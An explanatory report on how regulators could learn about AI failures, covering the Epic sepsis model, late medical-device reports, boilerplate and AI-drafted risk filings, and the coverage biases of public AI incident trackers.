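A well-known case of AI performing worse than its maker claimed came to light through research rather than incident reports. The software company Epic Systems sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can quickly damage organs, and early treatment saves lives.

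Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. After an alert, a patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay.

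Epic's figures were accurate under its own definition of sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on an imprecise definition. Epic could honestly have reported its figures of 76% to 83% in a risk assessment filed with a regulator. An official would have needed to know how the company defined sepsis to see the weakness.

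Incident reports probably wouldn't have revealed it either. Epic's model had no FDA clearance as a medical device, so there was no regular way to report its errors to MAUDE. Even with clearance, a hospital would have had little to report, since doctors also miss sepsis and one missed alert doesn't show that the model is worse than advertised. More such software may now come under the reporting rules. In 2026 the FDA cleared an early warning system that its maker describes as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

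Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. On the same measure, the new version scored between 82% and 92%, depending on the health system, and the old one between 65% and 84%. The new version did better at all four, but its lowest score was below the old version's highest. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

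A regulator would therefore learn little from a complaint about "the Epic sepsis model". In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. The second version also differed between sites, because each of the four health systems had adjusted it to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37.

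### Late reports

In a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Alexander Everhart and colleagues measured how promptly manufacturers report events. For each of the 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the company's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
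|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Some accounts of the study exaggerate the delays. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* begins by stating that companies sent over 1.2 million reports after the deadline. That number, nearly 30% of the total, includes reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. The study shows that 13.6% of all reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Delays were more common for the riskiest class of device, at 22.4%, than for the least risky, at 6.9%.

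Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports. The medical technology company BD sent the most, about a quarter. BD told MedTech Dive that it found these events when it reviewed two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that the reports were not delayed customer complaints. If so, BD's late reports partly reflect a more thorough search.

Late reports can mislead an analyst. Schneider writes that they often come in large batches. For one glucose monitor, the FDA received a steady flow of reports on time, and then all the late ones in the month the company announced a recall. An analyst counting reports by arrival date would have seen nothing unusual until the company had already acted. Counting by event date would show when the problem began, but only after the late reports arrived. Almost a third of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues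 collected also have no event date.

### Reports the public could not see

For about two decades, the FDA allowed some manufacturers to keep reports out of its public database, MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, they could send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that MAUDE had received 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions had gone into the non-public database. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old reports.

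The idea behind the programme was reasonable, because thousands of separate reports of a familiar fault take up staff time and add little. Under a newer arrangement, manufacturers can still send grouped summaries of certain malfunctions. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible, including 37 of the 43 that manufacturers later recalled. A summary does no harm if it states how many events it covers and appears alongside the individual reports. But an analyst who counts each summary as one report could count 500 occurrences of a fault as one.

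Companies can also hold reports back. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had collected thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Analysing the FDA's files could not have revealed the problem while Philips still held the reports.

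### What an AI form would have to ask

An AI incident form should have a field for the exact version of the system, including any changes the customer has made. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Without the version, a regulator can't tell whether an update caused a problem or fixed it.

The form should also have required fields for where and on whom the customer used the system, because none of the 943 device reports includes a location. These fields would cover the type of hospital and its mix of patients for the sepsis model, and the kind of job and the source of the applicants for hiring software.

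Usage should be easier to report for AI than for most medical devices, because software can count how often it runs. The customer or the vendor could state how many people the system has assessed since the last update and how many it flagged or rejected. The regulator could then calculate an error rate, though it would be too low wherever people missed errors.

For this reason, the form should include a field for how someone noticed the failure. If a company finds three errors by checking 1,000 randomly chosen cases, a regulator can estimate a rate of about 0.3%, but three errors that came up in complaints suggest that there are many more. The field would also protect careful companies, since a regulator could see that a long list of errors came from a thorough search.

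Even a good incident form would miss a slow decline, because nobody has a particular event to report. Babic and colleagues therefore propose quarterly updates, in which manufacturers would report results for different groups of patients and any significant changes to the training data or conditions of use. They admit that a manufacturer may not know that its customers' patients have changed. Detecting a decline also requires someone to find out the right answer in each case. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had sepsis, but the supermarket chain never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

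The chain could still compare how its software ranks similar applicants with and without career gaps. It might then report that version 4.2 of the software had ranked 18,000 applicants for shop-floor jobs at 60 branches since January. It might also report that, in a monthly check, applicants with gaps had reached the interview list half as often as others with similar experience. The regulator could ask every other employer using version 4.2 to run the same check.

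## Standard forms and copied text

Even if every company files on time and completes every field, the filings may be too similar for a regulator to learn much from them. This similarity between filings, even when they describe different systems, is called homogeneity. It usually comes from ordinary habits, such as reusing a template or hiring a consultant, so it can be severe even when nobody is hiding anything. One of the clearest examples comes from the oil industry.

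### The Gulf of Mexico spill plans

Oil companies had to file spill response plans to drill deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded, and oil began pouring into the Gulf. A congressional committee then asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their plans and compared them.

*Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that June, covers five oil companies' spill response plans. Each plan was more than 500 pages long, and one firm, The Response Group, had written all five. Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the plans were 90% identical. BP's and ExxonMobil's passages on an uncontrolled blowout were the same almost word for word.

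Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. *Oil companies' disaster plans criticized* (Schmitz, 2010) reported that the companies had pasted in text about marine life affected by the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Three plans gave the phone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005, according to the Press Herald. The US Department of the Interior had nevertheless approved the plans, Wolfarth writes on the campaign site PR Watch.

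Companies that work in the same waters with the same contractors may reasonably have similar plans. But the mention of walruses suggests that nobody at the companies or the department had read the text carefully. A regulator could look for similar mistakes in AI filings, such as an assessment of hiring software that mentions patients.

An official who read all five plans could not have picked out BP as the most dangerous company. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said BP appeared to have taken shortcuts that made a blowout more likely. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the hearing that his company would not have drilled the well that way. If they were right, the important difference was in how the companies drilled, but the passages the committee compared covered the response to a blowout.

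The comparison did reveal a shared weakness that nobody would have noticed from reading one plan. All five companies relied on the same contractor for spill equipment and on the same store of chemical dispersant in Mississippi, so responders to two large spills at once would have competed for the same supplies.

### How filings come to look alike

Regulators cause some of the similarity. If a form lists eight harms to tick, few companies will volunteer a ninth, and many will probably copy any example in the official guidance. Small compliance teams also have good reason to reuse text. In a survey by the professional association ISACA, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. If such a team has to assess 30 systems, it may write one assessment and adapt it for the others.

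Law firms spread the same wording across companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no specific rules on what companies must disclose about AI, so lawyers look at what other companies have filed. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) surveys this practice and gives advice on drafting. Such guides can help companies avoid mistakes, but they also lead more companies to use the same wording.

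Fear of lawsuits encourages companies to mention many risks and describe few of them in detail. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), a study of edits to US company filings, notes that shareholder class actions mostly accuse companies of leaving out bad news. A company can protect itself by listing every risk it can think of. But *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a study of UK company reports, suggests that specific statements about AI risks may create liability or put off investors.

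Customers of the same supplier may also copy its description of the product, because they can't see how the software works. Among the 2025 reports that Jaworski and Sutton studied, 98 named Microsoft as an AI supplier, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI. Another 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside supplier but didn't name it.

### Drafting by language models

Some companies now have language models write the first draft of their filings. At ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, executives edit sections that AI has drafted (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*).

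Researchers estimate how common AI-assisted writing is from patterns in the text. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed press releases, job advertisements and consumer complaints up to 2024. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial detector on about 3,000 US and Chinese government documents. The Pew Research Center looked for signs of AI authorship on 490,000 webpages.

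| Text | Date | Estimated use of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 18% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 14% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Six Chinese government and party sources | Early 2026 | 7% of text | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
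| Four US government sources | Early 2026 | 5% of text | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Webpages ending in .com | Early 2026 | 9.4% of pages | Pew Research Center |
| Webpages ending in .gov | Early 2026 | 0.8% of pages | Pew Research Center |

None of these figures covers AI risk assessments, and the detectors make mistakes. Liang and colleagues' method attributed to AI about 1.5% of complaints written before ChatGPT existed. It may also miss text from newer models that write more like people. The complaint figure matters because regulators use complaints to check what companies tell them.

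The closest evidence on risk assessments comes from the risk sections of US company filings. *When AI writes risk*, an Esade article by a co-author of the research, describes an analysis of more than five million sentences from 2019 to 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT came out, though this is a relative increase and they may still be a small share of the text. Sections with more AI writing were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised and less specific to the company. Investors traded less after such filings, and prices reacted more weakly. Companies with little to report may be more willing to let AI write the section, so AI may not be the cause of the missing detail.

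*More Than Human* found the opposite for earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. AI-generated language was associated with stronger market reactions and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, especially when the chief executive's own style was unclear. The two findings are compatible. An earnings call is about results the company already has, and AI can help explain them. Writing a risk section requires first working out what could go wrong, and a model that doesn't know the company well can only list what usually goes wrong elsewhere.

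AI drafting may also make the ideas in different documents more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of grant proposals to two US science agencies differed from projects the same agency had funded the year before. Scientists' own proposals and awards were less distinctive when they contained more AI writing. Among awards, a move from low to high AI use went with a drop in distinctiveness of four or five places on a scale of 100. When the researchers had a model rewrite old proposals without changing the science, the measure barely moved, so the drop probably reflects the ideas and not just the wording. They report an association and do not claim that AI caused the drop.

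Companies that draft their assessments with different AI models may still produce similar text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026), found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones in the same answers. It argues that much of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same question, and shows that better instructions produce more varied answers. Companies filling in a regulator's form also answer the same questions, so their answers will be somewhat similar whoever writes them.

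### How much a standard answer can tell

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an answer is before anyone reads it. If half the companies answer yes to a question and half answer no, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If every company gives the same answer, the entropy is 0, because the regulator could have predicted it.

To calculate entropy, multiply each answer's share by the logarithm (to base 2) of 1 divided by that share, then add the results. If 98% of companies tick "low risk" and 2% tick "high risk":

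Entropy = 0.98 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much a company's answer reduces the regulator's uncertainty about whether its system will fail. It can't exceed the entropy of the answer, so an answer with 0.14 bits of entropy gives the regulator at most 0.14 bits of information about failure, and usually far less.

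Suppose 10,000 companies file and 500 of their systems later fail. The table compares two possible forms. On both, the systems of companies that tick "high risk" fail about four times as often as the others.

| | Ticked "high risk" | Of these, failed | Ticked "low risk" | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 200 | 40 (20%) | 9,800 | 460 (4.7%) |
| Form B | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |

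The mutual information is about 0.004 bits for form A and 0.015 bits for form B. Knowing exactly who will fail would provide 0.29 bits, so neither form helps the regulator much, though form B provides about three and a half times as much information as form A. With form A, 460 of the 500 failures are among the companies that ticked "low risk". Even if all 200 "high risk" systems failed, the regulator would still miss 300 failures.

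But mutual information is an average over all companies, and a regulator with few staff may care more about finding some failures quickly. If it can inspect only 200 companies, it would find 40 failures using form A, but only about 16 by inspecting a random 200 of the companies that ticked "high risk" on form B. A rare answer can be valuable, provided that companies give it honestly. If most companies tick "low risk" on legal advice, the other 2% may just be the most candid.

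High entropy doesn't guarantee useful information either. If companies ticked boxes at random, each box would have 1 bit of entropy and zero mutual information. Free text can have the same problem, because a language model can word one standard paragraph in 300 different ways. Software that looks for copied sentences would find none, but the regulator would learn nothing new from the 300 versions.

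Text copied from suppliers adds little once the regulator knows the product. Suppose three vendors share the market equally and every customer copies its vendor's paragraph. Each copied paragraph then carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, all of which the vendor's name would also provide.

### AI risks in company reports

Jaworski and Sutton ran the most direct test so far of whether software can extract useful information about AI risks from thousands of company documents. They collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. A keyword search found 24,189 passages that mentioned AI, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each one, for example as describing a use of AI, a risk or an actual harm.

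The model also rated each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, depending on how specific it was. Boilerplate could appear in almost any report, as in "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm could happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains both. The researchers' example is a company that spends £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a set date.

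The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But of the 643 reports that mentioned it in 2025, only 67 were substantive on AI risk, or 4.3% of all reports that year. Most of the others were moderate, and only about one in nine was boilerplate, so companies usually named a type of risk but did not explain it. The substantive share of reports that mention AI risk has stayed near 10% since 2023, so companies have not become more specific as they gained experience.

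The 4.3% may be slightly too low, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones therefore counted as moderate. They checked the model's labels against one person's for 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were correct. It was much less reliable at sorting them into ten types of risk. Because only one person labelled the passages, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

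The reports contained almost nothing about actual harm. The model labelled passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had caused, but when the researchers read the passages, they found that only four reports did. They think so few reports describe harm mainly because companies report incidents elsewhere. Four cases are too few to test whether companies that wrote more about AI risks were more or less likely to cause harm.

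Whether a report mentions AI risk at all was also most informative for a short time. When 2.8% of reports mentioned it, the entropy was 0.18 bits. When 41.2% did, the entropy was 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. Of the 339 reports from early 2026, 66.4% mentioned it, and the entropy had already fallen to 0.92 bits. If nearly every company mentions AI risk in a few years, readers will learn no more from whether a report mentions it than they did in 2020.

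A US study found almost the same rise with a simpler method. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously*, searched for AI keywords in more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of these disclosures were generic or gave few details about how the company would limit the risk. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some may fear competitors or criminals who use AI, while others may be copying a standard warning. A regulator that assumed every company mentioning AI also uses it would therefore overestimate how many do.

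Companies wrote all these documents for investors. An AI regulator could ask for more detail, but more detailed requests don't always produce better answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, and that researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved.

### Changes in repetitive text

Repetition has advantages too. Regulators can only count answers together if they mean the same thing, which is why drug regulators code adverse reactions with a shared dictionary, MedDRA. If a company files nearly the same text every year, any change is easy to find and may be important.

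Cohen and colleagues tested this idea on US company filings from 1995 to 2014. They compared each filing with the same company's earlier one, then followed the company's share price. Shares in companies that had changed their text did worse than shares in those that had not. An investor who bought shares in the unchanged companies and bet against the others would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard measures of risk explain. For changes to the section on risks, the figure was over 22%. Changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. About 86% of the changes made the text more negative.

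One of the examples is Baxter, a medical products company. In its filing for 2009, it mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the year before, and mentioned recalls 50% more often. It had previously warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump, and now it warned of "substantial additional charges". The share price didn't move when Baxter published the filing in February 2010. About ten weeks later the company had to recall the pump, and around that time its shares fell by more than 20%. A reader who compared the two filings could have spotted the warning without knowing anything about pumps.

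AI harms may not show up as clearly in filings. After the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies rarely added anything about the type of harm to their securities filings. Baxter stood to lose a lot of money over its pump, while an employer usually loses nothing by rejecting a job applicant. Cohen and colleagues measured averages over thousands of companies, and many individual edits mean very little. A regulator could use changes to decide which filings to read first, but would need other evidence before acting.

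AI drafting could make this method less useful. If a company has a model rewrite its assessment every year, most sentences will change even when nothing has happened. Companies may also learn to hide changes. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that investors now use AI to compare filings across years, and that some companies word their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss unwelcome information.

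A regulator could avoid much of this problem by showing each company its previous answers and asking it to change only what is out of date and explain each change. Some companies would change nothing to save time. But the regulator's staff could skip unchanged answers, and a company that left a false one in place would have confirmed it again.

### Fixed fields and free text

The fixed part of an AI form should ask for facts that differ between systems, such as the product, its version, its purpose and the number of people it affects. It should avoid asking companies to rate their own risk. Two employers might both tick "low risk" for career gaps, even if one shortlists applicants with gaps for interview 95% as often as other applicants and the other does so only 60% as often. If the form asked for that percentage, the regulator could see the difference.

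Some judgments can also go into fixed fields if companies have to choose between answers. If they can tick any number of eight hazards, cautious companies will tick all eight, and the regulator will learn nothing from their answers. If they must pick the most serious hazard, the answer can provide up to 3 bits of information. Companies could still all pick the same one on legal advice, and the regulator would learn less about the other seven, so the regulator might ask for the top two or three.

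Free text is best for what the regulator can't anticipate. A company could describe what surprised it in testing or use, and the last time a person overruled the system. Truthful answers would be hard to copy from a vendor or another employer. The list of hazards also needs an "other" option with room for a description. If several employers wrote about career gaps there, the regulator could add them to the list the next year. For this to work, someone has to read the descriptions, or software has to sort them accurately.

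Forms should have a separate item for AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,856 notices about AI that US companies filed after significant events. Almost all concerned business matters, such as partnerships and financial results. The researchers propose an item for AI incidents and a permanent annual section on AI risks and on the outside suppliers a company depends on. They modelled this on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they believe has made incident reports faster and easier to compare.

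Vendors should file one description of each product, and the employers that use it should link to that description. This would remove hundreds of copies and leave each employer to describe only its own use of the software. The links would also show how many employers depend on the same product, much as comparing the oil companies' plans revealed their common contractor. If a vendor corrected its description, the regulator would know at once which employers' assessments might be out of date.

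Standard forms do not remove companies' fear of lawsuits. A regulator could publish the fixed fields and keep the free text confidential, which might make companies more candid. But researchers and rejected applicants could not check the confidential text, and a court might still order its release.

After the first year, the regulator should calculate the entropy of the answers to each fixed question and look closely at the questions that almost everyone answered the same way. It could drop or reword a question about whether a company takes privacy seriously. But it should keep a question about whether the system has wrongly rejected anyone, even if 98% of companies answer no, because it should call the other 2% first.

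## What public AI incident trackers can and cannot show

Public incident trackers collect reports of AI harm, mostly from the news, whether or not the company involved wants them public. A regulator could use them to check what companies write in their risk assessments. But journalists cover some kinds of harm far more than others, so a tracker can show that a kind of failure exists but seldom how common it is or whether it is becoming more common.

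### The four main trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to report alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where incident reporting has made flying much safer, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the first half of 2026. Only 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, mostly after happening to read an article about an incident, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

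The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated. It takes groups of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The public can't submit reports, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes.

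The AIAAIC Repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them by hand. It also covers controversies and events that might have caused harm.

According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own, so it can't independently confirm anything in that database.

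| Tracker | Source of entries | Size | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers, checked by editors | 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026 | Harms and technical causes, under several optional schemes |
| AIM | News feed, sorted by language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026 | Harm, severity, people affected, location |
| AIAAIC | Submissions and public sources, checked by hand | 1,478 entries in a 2026 study | Risk, harm, sector, system |
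| MIT | AIID | Depends on AIID | Cause, type of risk, severity |

### Duplicates and labels

The trackers' totals are hard to compare because an entry can mean different things. AIID editors group all reports about one event into a single incident, but some entries describe one death and others hundreds of cases. The AIID also has a category for "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as later events with causes and harms similar to those of an earlier incident. If the same ranking software failed in the same way at 300 employers, editors could record one incident and many variants.

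AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window. Newspapers often return to an incident months later, when a lawsuit begins or a court rules, and AIM may then count it again. Its filters also let through general articles about a trend. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three trackers that collect incidents, they removed AIM entries that involved no actual harm, repeated another entry, described events before 2016 or were already in the other two trackers. That left 6,129 AIM incidents in September 2026, compared with the 9,218 AIM had listed some months earlier.

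The AIID offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but Sidhu and colleagues write that none covers the whole database. One scheme records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail, and marks each answer as known or potential. The MIT scheme for causes records whether a person or the AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. MIT's separate scheme for risks has 24 types, which Allmendinger and colleagues also used for securities filings. A regulator that wants to find a faulty product needs the technical cause, which news articles often don't give.

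Cohen's kappa measures how well two people or programs agree on labels. It is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model label their incidents, and on a sample of 100, the kappa between its labels and a person's was 0.92. A second model agreed with the first almost as well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), but less well on which organisation had used the system (0.66 to 0.84). Both models came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

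People don't always agree on whether an incident matches a question. Mengesha and colleagues asked three or four people to match entries in the AI Incident Database to precise questions. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for a question about injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for one about chatbots. A language model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with each other, but the group was too small to show which is more reliable.

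### Which incidents reach the news

An incident has to pass six filters to enter a tracker, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record must exist, and it must reach someone who reports it. The tracker must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the tracker's definition. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, one in 64 would enter the tracker.

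Applicants would probably not notice the career-gap problem in hiring software, so it would not reach a public incident tracker. Even if an applicant suspected the software, the employer would need to have kept the rankings, and a journalist would then need to take an interest.

The incidents most likely to reach a public tracker are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

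A company's fame also affects how many of its incidents are recorded. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings. These companies have so many users that they would have many incidents even if their systems were unusually safe. They are also more newsworthy than a little-known vendor of hiring software. A regulator that used trackers to choose whom to inspect would mostly inspect companies that journalists already watch.

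### More use, more coverage or more danger

The AIID held 551 incidents in July 2023, according to *AI for All* (2024), and 657 in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). By the first half of 2026, the total had more than doubled. Some of the new entries describe old events, but most people would still take such a rise to mean that AI is becoming more dangerous.

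It need not mean that. The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a system three times as much as last year, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists cover twice the share of harms. Reports would triple (3 × ½ × 2 = 3) even though each use has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these factors. An analyst first writes a question that names the people at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the event to count and the period. For hiring software, the question might be, "Of the applicants with career gaps whom the software ranks, how many does it wrongly reject each year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, preferably from official data. Otherwise, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts, and gives up if the plausible range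 is wider than a factor of 100.

The two trends place a problem in one of four categories. A problem is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use isn't rising. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces at least as much danger as before, and "receding" if neither measure is getting worse. If the evidence can't establish both trends, the problem is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues tried this method on five questions.

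| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars in the US, 2024 to 2025 | Reports rose from 537 to 1,021 | Miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million | Mitigating |
| US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million | Conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million | Mitigating |
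| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, but rose across the whole sector | No usable estimate | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in the US | A few known cases a year | Use probably rising, with no survey since 2020 | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams in the US, 2024 to 2025 | Complaints about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 | No usable estimate | Unclassifiable |

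The result for self-driving cars is the most convincing. US law requires companies to report these cars' crashes, and reports per million miles fell from about nine to between five and six. The mileage is partly extrapolated, but only a large error in it would reverse the result.

The chatbot result is weaker than it looks in the table. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's published figures on the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning and on how often its models respond badly, and applied them to all chatbots. They calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so the fall in harm per conversation reflects only the improvement that OpenAI reported. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true result could be different. Even in the researchers' own model, the probability of "mitigating" is only 59%.

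The trackers contributed very little to either result. A search of the AIID found two entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The program estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two general reports, not from reports of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues use such counts only as a minimum. They also say the method won't discover new ways for AI to cause harm, because the analyst has to know what to ask about.

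### Phases borrowed from public health

During an epidemic, health authorities can judge whether a disease is spreading, stable or in decline, even though they often can't count infections accurately. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this idea to AI. They define six phases for a type of incident: not yet observed, rare, rapidly expanding, common without effective controls, common but controlled, and rare because of controls. To identify the phase, they adjust the number of incidents for reporting delays, exposure and public attention. Each phase calls for a different policy, such as early monitoring for a rare harm or mandatory reporting for a common one.

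California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so AIID entries about these cars can be checked against official data. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month from 2019 to early 2025, once from AIID entries and once from the mandatory reports. The two phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06), so the AIID gave almost no information about the phase in the official data. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports.

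Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from reading the AIID's entries than from an automated count of them. From the articles, they identified three turning points for self-driving cars in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Their argument is plausible, but they already knew how events had turned out when they identified these points. The turning points also reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, as they acknowledge, rather than in how safe the cars were.

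Their other case is deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), which have no official count. They studied 296 AIID incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and measured public attention by Google searches. After adjusting for both, they found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023.

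The rise remained when the researchers varied their assumptions, but bookmarks are a crude measure of how many people use a tool to deceive others. The choice of phase was less certain than the rise. The full set of rules classified deepfakes as common but controlled, but Abraham and colleagues called them common without effective controls because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. The two labels would suggest quite different policies.

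### What researchers have learned from trackers

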